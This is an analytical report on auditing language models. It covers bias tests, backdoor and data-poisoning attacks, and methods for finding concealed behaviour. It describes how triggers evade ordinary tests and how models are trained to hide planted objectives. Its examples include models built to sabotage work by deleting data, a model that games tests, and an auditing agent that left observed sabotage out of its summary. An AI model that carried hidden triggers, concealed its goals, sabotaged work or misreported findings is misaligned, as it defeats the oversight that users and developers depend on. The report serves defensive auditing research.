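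### Hiring tests with realistic details

A model can pass such an audit and still be biased in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took about 110 real résumés from IT workers, varied the names to signal race or sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In this simple setting, four open-weight models had racial gaps in interview recommendation rates below about 2 percentage points.

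The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, and whenever a bias appeared it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's description, which might have explained the bias, made little difference.

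The gaps also depended on the form of the answer. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they had to reason first. The bias returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. A validator therefore needs the employer's actual prompt and should test again whenever the employer changes it.

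The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or sex as a reason. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning on 63 résumés where it had changed its decision when the name changed.

White-box access did help. The researchers found the direction u in a model's activations that best separated the two groups, using a different, synthetic set of examples. They then moved each activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

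$$v'=v-\left(\langle v,u\rangle-b\right)u$$

This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test. It also reduced a gap that appeared when names were replaced with membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or a mostly White college. A college can signal prestige as well as race, so that gap alone didn't show which of the two the model was responding to. But a direction learned from race in unrelated examples removed much of the gap, so the model was probably responding to race.

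These figures may not carry over to other employers. The prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the researchers compared only Black with White and male with female. They mention a larger study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2%.

The direction of a bias can also change from one model to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 paired job postings to each of 14 models released over three years, and found that the racial bias reversed between older and newer models. With that many independent pairs, and decisions flipping in 5% of them, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, so validators can measure even small gaps. A validator should test for bias in both directions and should not assume that results from an old version hold for a new one.

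### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known paired-prompt audit outside hiring is CrowdStrike's test of whether political context affects the security of the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. The company published it in full in November 2025. It ran each of 50 tasks five times in each of 121 contexts, for a total of 30,250 responses. A scoring model rated each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

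The headline result is a rise from 19% to 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

The published percentages allow a rough check of whether chance could explain the rise. This is an illustration and not CrowdStrike's own analysis. With 250 independent responses on each side and a pooled rate of 23.1%,

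$$z=\frac{0.272-0.190}{\sqrt{0.231\times0.769\times\left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{250}\right)}}\approx2.2$$

A single comparison is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, so the headline result would be significant on its own. It would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 121 comparisons, because z would then have to exceed about 3.5, which would take a rise of roughly 14 points.

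The responses are not independent either. Five answers to one task tend to share its difficulties, so 250 responses give less information than 250 separate tasks would. But both sides of the comparison used the same 50 tasks, so some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. A better analysis would calculate the difference for each task and test whether the average of the 50 differences is above zero, but CrowdStrike's post does not include results by task.

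CrowdStrike does not name the statistical test behind its significant results for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, or say whether it corrected for multiple comparisons. Those results can still hold even if the headline result is weak. CrowdStrike lists 13 named organizations, 12 general settings and 9 geopolitical options, where the settings and the options each include "none". The total of 121 configurations fits a design that combined only the general settings with geopolitics, since 12 × 9 + 13 = 121. Tibet would then appear in 12 configurations, with 3,000 responses in total. Even a 4-point rise across all of them would give a z of about 3.8, if the responses were independent.

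CrowdStrike did not publish that pooled figure. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects the company of picking out a particularly bad result, since it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other projects in Tibet.

The scorer's 91% accuracy was measured on only 85 responses, fewer than one per configuration, which is too few to tell whether it was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet.

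CrowdStrike's evidence on refusals is stronger. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 wrote out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. The refusals also make the security comparison harder to interpret, because R1 may have refused some kinds of task more often than others.

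CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security software and its post ends with an invitation to try it. An earlier release, in September 2025, had somewhat different figures. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, about 23% of standard responses were insecure or faulty, compared with more than 42% for projects linked to the Islamic State. DeepSeek had not officially responded when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

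### Attempts to reproduce the result

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes a direct attempt at replication by two researchers. They ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, and saw no noticeable difference. They also tried yes-or-no scoring, general programming problems, and 282 samples from a security benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model. None of these showed an effect.

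The attempt was too small to provide more than weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 responses per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only slightly more than a quarter of the time. The scoring also differed from CrowdStrike's, with the researchers' judge marking 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger. The researchers warned that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

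A larger follow-up came from the defence contractor Booz Allen. For Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), the company tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the model that it was working for a US federal agency changed its vulnerability score by the following amounts:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
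| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

These percentages come without margins of error. Because of refusals, only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs received a vulnerability score, an average of about 7.5 for each combination of the five models and 27 contexts.

The technical appendix lists four neutral controls, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club, which is an improvement on CrowdStrike's design. But the published comparison is with a prompt that has no context. Booz Allen also included a Chinese government agency in its tests, but the figures omit that result, which would have helped distinguish a bias against the United States from a reaction to any government work.

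Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, but it recommends banning Chinese models from US government work. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. The technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik told Fox News that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to verify its causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought the practical difference was probably small.

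Similar tests on other models suggest that context can affect code without affecting its security. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B that they were assisting developers of various nationalities, sexes and levels of experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, the researchers found no systematic pattern in security flaws. This is only mildly reassuring because the tasks were programming puzzles, which give a model few chances to mishandle passwords or payments.

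Their results on correctness show why neutral controls matter. Compared with a prompt that had no description of the user, Gemini's correctness fell by an average of 1.54 points, while GPT-OSS's improved by 3.4 to 5.7% with each of the 18 descriptions. Because every description helped GPT-OSS, the likely cause is the presence of a description rather than its content. A validator who had tested only one nationality might have mistaken the improvement for favouritism.

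### Possible causes of the DeepSeek result

If the effect in R1 is real, it could come from bad associations learned from content rules, as CrowdStrike suggests, but there are other possible explanations. DeepSeek may have trained the model to do worse work for certain groups, though CrowdStrike doubts this and Heim finds intent implausible in the models Booz Allen tested. The training data may instead contain few good programming examples connected with places such as Tibet, a possibility The Decoder mentions.

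A validator can narrow down these explanations without DeepSeek's help. The September release also linked Taiwan to weaker code, and thin data is a poor explanation for that because Taiwan has a large technology industry. A validator could test the thin-data explanation further by trying small places with no political significance to Beijing, such as Greenland. The Islamic State result fits bad associations better than favouritism towards Beijing, because the group has a terrible reputation almost everywhere.

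Intent is much harder to establish from outside. A secret loyalty planted on purpose and a side effect of content rules could produce the same pattern of answers. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the bias in the algorithm they studied because they knew what its developer had trained it to predict. CrowdStrike had no comparable information about R1's training.

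## Backdoored models and why ordinary tests pass them

A validator can find a bias with ordinary prompts, but whoever plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that the usual tests are unlikely to contain. Since 2017, researchers have planted backdoors in their own models to find out how little an attacker needs and how much the test scores change.

### Two aims in one training objective

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network. The customer holds back some test examples and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches a chosen minimum. A malicious trainer therefore wants a network that reaches this minimum but gives the trainer's chosen answers whenever the trigger is present.

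Both aims fit into one training objective. Let f with weights θ be the model, x an input, y its correct answer, τ(x) the same input with the trigger added, and p the payload. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the desired one. The attacker wants weights that make this sum small:

$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]}_{\text{normal behaviour on clean inputs}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x)),p)\right]}_{\text{payload on triggered inputs}}$$

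The number λ sets how much the payload counts relative to normal behaviour. An attacker who can only add training examples doesn't control the objective directly, but a developer who unknowingly trains on the mixed data minimises the same sum, with λ equal to the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

Improving one part of the sum hardly worsens the other, because they concern different inputs. A network with millions or billions of weights can usually learn a special rule for triggered inputs while its behavior on other inputs changes very little. A high score on a test set without the trigger is therefore no evidence against a backdoor.

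Testing on held-out data can even raise a backdoored model's score. A test set held out from a poisoned dataset may include triggered examples with the payload marked as the correct answer. The test would then count the model's answer as correct each time the backdoor worked.

### Where a backdoor can enter

An attacker can plant a backdoor at several points in a model's development, from the training data to the finished file. In the table below, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

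| Point of entry | Who could use it | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Anyone whose pages or edits end up in a developer's collection | A small part of the pretraining data |
| Purchased or shared datasets | The seller, the host or a contributor | Part of one dataset, often a small one |
| A contractor's training run | The contractor or its staff | The whole training procedure |
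| A downloaded checkpoint | Whoever published or re-uploaded it | The weights the next developer starts from |
| Direct edits to weights | An insider, or someone with a stolen account | The finished file |

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. The paper adds that attackers could also infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this route less.

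How a backdoor got into a model also affects how much help a validator can expect. A developer whose web data was poisoned may gladly open its records to find out what happened, but a developer who planted the backdoor will not, and neither will an insider who still has access to the records.

### Traffic signs and safety training

Gu and colleagues built their best-known example from a detector for US traffic signs, using 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They trained three backdoored versions to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a trigger was present. Each version had a different trigger, a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign.

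A detector trained without a backdoor scored 90.0% on clean images, and the backdoored versions scored 87.1% to 90.2%. When the trigger was added, the backdoored versions misread 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs, with one attempt per image. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. One of the backdoored detectors labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

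The version that averaged 87.1% was only 76.3% accurate on speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the clean detector. A validator who scored each type of sign separately and had a clean detector for comparison could have noticed the 12-point difference. Most customers have no clean detector to compare against, and would probably conclude that speed-limit signs are harder to recognise.

Retraining a backdoored model for a new task weakened the backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US traffic sign detector and retrained its final layers on Swedish signs. The retrained detector was 74.9% accurate on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a Swedish detector built from a US detector with no backdoor. On images containing the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%.

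Language models usually go through safety training after pretraining, but this training can leave a backdoor in place. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then gave the models safety training, which the backdoors survived. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a range of safety methods that failed to remove them, and Souly and colleagues note that they were more likely to persist in larger models.

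Safety training may leave a backdoor in place if its prompts don't contain the trigger, because the model already behaves well on those prompts and the training has little to correct. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining and had full control over the process, so their result does not settle whether an outsider who can only publish text on the web could plant one.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

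Before Souly and colleagues' study, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they learn from more text. To test this assumption, the team pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens, about 20 per weight. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's data.

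The payload was gibberish. To detect it, the team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

For the largest model, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When the team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

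Souly and colleagues also tested phrases similar to the trigger. The fine-tuned models mostly kept refusing harmful requests that contained these phrases. A validator trying to guess a trigger may therefore get no sign that a guess was close.

The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of a crude backdoor, which made models output gibberish, in pretrained models that had not gone through realistic post-training. It is not an estimate of how many documents it would take to compromise a finished product. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

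### A backdoor that survives the whole training process

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues traced the effects of poisoned data through to a finished agent, a model that acts through software tools. Their agent carried out requests by issuing commands to a computer, and the payload was a command to download and run an attacker's program.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied three stages of clean post-training, which used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for completing command-line tasks.

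They compared two kinds of trigger. One was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request. The other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for instance on a web page. The table gives attack success rates after all training, averaged over three training runs and measured on about 1,000 prompts per trigger.

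| Model size (weights) | File path, one attempt | File path, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the results for 32 attempts because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Those results are a fair measure of the danger over a long deployment, but the single-attempt rate is closer to what a validator would see after running each triggered prompt once.

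If the rare string had a 1.8% chance of working on every attempt, regardless of the prompt, 32 attempts would have succeeded at least once on roughly 40% of prompts. They did so on only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. A validator who suspects a particular trigger should therefore try it in many different tasks instead of repeating one.

Success rates also varied widely around these averages. For the 4-billion-weight model and the file-path trigger, the single-attempt rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three training runs. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more. With the same trigger and model size, a different wording produced only 3.2% success, even with 32 attempts.

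None of this was visible in the benchmark scores. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the more successfully poisoned models gave the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They gave the exact command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. No post-trained model produced the payload on a standard set of 300 command-line prompts without the trigger.

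A validator who tests a parent model to clear its descendants may test too early. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-weight model had an average single-attempt success rate of 3.8% after pretraining and 48.7% after the first stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Clean post-training taught it the format, and the backdoor then became much easier to trigger.

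In all of their runs with 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate after post-training was 0.0%, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-weight model produced the payload on 1.4% of prompts when given 32 attempts at each, and in 0.07% of single attempts. That was a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, so the small differences are probably noise.

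Three differences from Souly and colleagues' experiment could each explain why Hu and colleagues needed more documents. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the earlier experiment, so 250 of them contained much less text. Their payload was a precise command rather than gibberish, and it had to survive post-training.

It is uncertain how practical the attack would be against the largest models. Poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 10 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could insert. If a roughly fixed number of documents is enough, as Souly and colleagues found for their simpler payloads, an attacker would need far less text. Hu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often on larger models, and they expect even larger ones to be at least as vulnerable. They could not afford to test this, and they do not know how well a backdoor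 would survive the extra stage of training on high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining.

### Microsoft's warnings about altered checkpoints

An attacker who can change a model's finished weights can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. On 10 November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* warned that someone could backdoor a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The underlying paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), covered three open-weight models. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had discovered the central idea on its own in February. The researchers informed security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere before publishing.

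Editing seven neurons in one model with 8 billion weights made it produce the payload in at least 98.8% of recorded test sessions that contained the trigger. Success rates for the other two models ranged from 51% to 99.5%, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). These rates measure how often a model produced a harmless test command, not how often a complete attack succeeded.

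The edits may have slightly weakened one of the models. Its pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents' command-line skills, fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. Those percentages match 41 and 37 passes out of 88 tasks. If those were the actual counts, the difference is four tasks, which could easily be chance. A buyer who saw only the lower score would have no reason to be suspicious.

The trigger can also be a condition that has not yet occurred when the model is tested. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example in which a change of date activates the backdoor. A validator who tested that agent before the date, with the computer's clock set correctly, would see only normal behaviour. Microsoft also found that AI agents can spot the edits that plant such backdoors when they examine the model's weights, especially if they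 can compare them with the original weights.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's code. A company that downloads a model and trains it further takes on both risks from outside suppliers.

### Laboratory demonstrations and real attacks

All the backdoors described so far are laboratory demonstrations. Researchers planted them in models they controlled, knew the triggers and measured the results. None of these studies documents an attacker planting a backdoor in a model's weights and using it against real victims.

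Zeng and colleagues describe the closest case, a public proof of concept from 2023. The company Mithril Security edited an open-weight language model to repeat one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The upload showed that an altered model could reach a public download page, but the uploaders were researchers demonstrating the risk.

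Pogorelec and The Hacker News both report that Microsoft has not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique. That statement covers only one technique and what one company can observe. An untriggered backdoor leaves no incident to investigate, and a triggered one may look like an ordinary error or break-in. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that attackers have not tried it.

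### What 10,000 clean answers can establish

Suppose a validator runs 10,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate on such prompts is r, the chance of that result is (1 − r) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

$$(1-r)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}=0.03\%$$

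The validator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This limit applies only to prompts chosen independently and in the same way as those in the test, and only if the validator would recognise a failure. The test would almost certainly reveal at least one example of an ordinary fault that affects one request in a thousand.

An ordinary test's chance of activating a backdoor depends on how often the trigger appears in its prompts. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger and the payload always follows, a test of 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of activating the backdoor. The validator would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance.

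An attacker can make a test far less likely to include the trigger by choosing one that ordinary text never contains. If the trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, it could be any of 125 trillion sequences. Even if each of the 10,000 prompts were 1,000 tokens long and no sequence appeared twice, the test would cover fewer than one in 10 million of them.

After release, the attacker can send the model as many inputs containing the trigger as they like, and the 0.03% bound does not apply to those inputs. Hu and colleagues' largest model could pass a 10,000-prompt test that included no file paths from the targeted company. But when a request included one, the model produced the payload about 51% of the time, roughly 1,700 times the bound.

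Even a test that includes the trigger can miss the backdoor. The rare string produced the payload in only 1.8% of single attempts, so a validator who already had the trigger would need to try it on about 165 randomly chosen prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

Some backdoors occasionally produce their payload on clean prompts, which can expose them. Hu and colleagues' post-trained models produced the payload in up to 0.06% of answers when the researchers removed the rare string from the test tasks. In one setup, Microsoft's edited 8-billion-weight model produced its payload in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. At 0.06%, a test of 10,000 similar prompts would produce about six payloads. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong would count them as six more mistakes, but a validator who read the unusual answers might notice the same unexplained command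 in all six.

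## Searching for hidden behaviour by querying the model

Ordinary prompts rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so a validator who can only send queries needs ways to make hidden behaviour more likely to appear. The validator may not know the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Researchers compare methods on models in which they have planted a behaviour themselves, so they can check whether an auditor has found it.

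### What a direct question misses

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether it has hidden instructions or biases. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AuditBench* on test models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They report that, before being trained to conceal a behaviour, models that had learned it from documents describing it disclosed it in about 51% of answers, compared with about 9% for models that had learned it from example conversations. Training the models not to disclose the behaviour cut both rates sharply. An attacker could do the same, so a model's denial is poor evidence that it has no hidden behaviour.

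Some behaviours appear only in certain settings. One of these test models becomes steadily peppier over a conversation, which a single question cannot reveal. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. A validator can look for such behaviours by varying the length of the conversation, the user's supposed job and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

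Three other methods exploit the way chat models work. In a chat, software marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. A language model continues text, but here it normally writes only the assistant's turns. Training a model to keep a secret concentrates on those turns, so it may have less effect on text the model writes elsewhere.

In prefilling, the validator writes the first few words of the assistant's answer and lets the model continue. This prevents the answer from opening with a refusal, and the most likely continuation may be the secret. The validator can also have the model write the user's turn. If the model learned its behaviour from conversations with a particular kind of user, it may write as that kind of user, which gives the validator a clue about the trigger. In raw text completion, the validator leaves out the markers that separate the turns and supplies a fragment,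 such as the opening of a letter. The model may then write something like the documents it trained on.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these methods on three kinds of model. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed a coded instruction in its prompt, and the third answered as though it knew the user's sex. The researchers had trained all three not to reveal this information when asked directly. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret.

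Prefilling and writing the user's turn let the auditor uncover the coded instruction and the user's sex more than 90% of the time. These methods worked much less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results. White-box tools also beat the baseline in the two easier settings, but by a smaller margin. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations during the refusal often contain no trace of the secret.

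A real validator would have a harder task. The auditor in these tests was looking for a known kind of secret, and could guess the user's sex correctly half the time by chance. It also had five guesses at the coded instruction.

### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one group plants a problem in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known auditing game in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model, the automatic scorer used in training, even where those scores were mistaken. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found it.

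Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Researchers therefore replaced the teams with investigator agents, which are language models that question another model, form hypotheses and test them. Some earlier investigators, such as those in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), used one exchange at a time to look for behaviours that a person had specified in advance, whereas an agent in an auditing game has to work out which behaviour to look for.

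Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that played the game of Marks and colleagues. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use tools for interpreting activations. In one run, it used those tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it confirmed by asking the model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Because it tended to fixate on its first ideas, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, raising the success rate to 42%. Even the higher rate may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers had used the same game to develop it.

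Anthropic found that data search and interpretability tools were key to winning its auditing game, and a validator with only query access has neither. In a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), query audits missed a model's loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

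An investigator agent can also collect good evidence and then lose it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, starting from about 700 different instructions.

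Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the results without knowing which models were which, and classified all five correctly. The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. For the other two, the agent recorded clear sabotage in individual conversations but left it out of its overall summary. These incidents barely changed the averages, because even the harmless models behaved erratically fairly often. Bowman found the incidents by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

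A validator should therefore read the most unusual conversations as well as the summary. The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### AuditBench

Testing an audit on one hidden objective gives little idea of how it would do on others. Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only when a particular subject comes up, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or scepticism about specific laws on AI.

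To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which it had appeared. They then trained every model not to disclose the behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method used only good examples of non-disclosure, while the stronger one also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods produced four models per behaviour.

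The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. In each run it wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers compared 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added one tool. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 for each model under investigation.

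| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user turns or text completion, with prompts the agent wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Batches of varied prefills | 51.6% |
| Batches of user turns in varied contexts | 53.2% |
| Batches of varied text completions | 58.0% |

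In the last three rows, the agent used tools that had a second language model write 20 or 100 prompts at a time, ran them all on the model under test, and returned the results. The agent did much better with these tools than with the same methods when it wrote the prompts itself. Some of that gain may come from asking more questions, because the tools' output did not count toward the 25,000-token limit.

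Generated user turns were especially good at exposing the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, which resembles a backdoor whose trigger is the user's employer. The plain agent rarely found it, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent had the model write user turns, some invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. This exposed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations, both with the weaker concealment.

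Text completion, the best tool overall, worked much better when researchers had planted the behaviour by training on documents rather than conversations. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on conversation-trained models. The gap makes sense because raw text completion brings out documents, and many hidden behaviours may not come from documents describing them. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment, no tool beat the plain agent by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

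A success in AuditBench is also weaker than a finding in a real audit. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if one of its ten guesses was right. A validator who reported all ten guesses would usually make several false accusations. The success rates do not measure how often the agent would make a convincing case against a clean model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also corrected a fault in their test models. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs for the stronger concealment method contained a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. As a result, some models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The figures here are the corrected ones.

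### When white-box tools help

Five of the tools in AuditBench used the models' activations. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features, many of which match recognisable topics. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations, and the logit lens shows which words a middle layer would predict. The other two steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations as it writes, either to make it more honest or to imitate the effect of prefilling.

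| How the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour | Average for white-box tools, compared with the plain agent |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker concealment | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations, weaker concealment | Less than 1 point apart |
| Documents, stronger concealment | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations, stronger concealment | 3.8 points worse |

Steering towards honesty accounts for much of the harm, reducing the overall success rate to 22.3%. The published figures imply that the other four tools averaged about 3 points better than the plain agent across all 56 models, and they helped a lot in some cases. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI laws, the plain agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. But the agent succeeded in 15 when it used batches of prefills or text completions.

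Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why a tool that brings up useful evidence may not help the agent. The first is that agents often don't use it. They never tried ordinary text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

A noisy tool can also draw the agent away from a better approach. Honesty steering often made models report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as the plain agent did. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the plain agent, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

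Finally, recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Sparse autoencoders showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have connected these features to the cheating, so the gap may narrow as agents improve.

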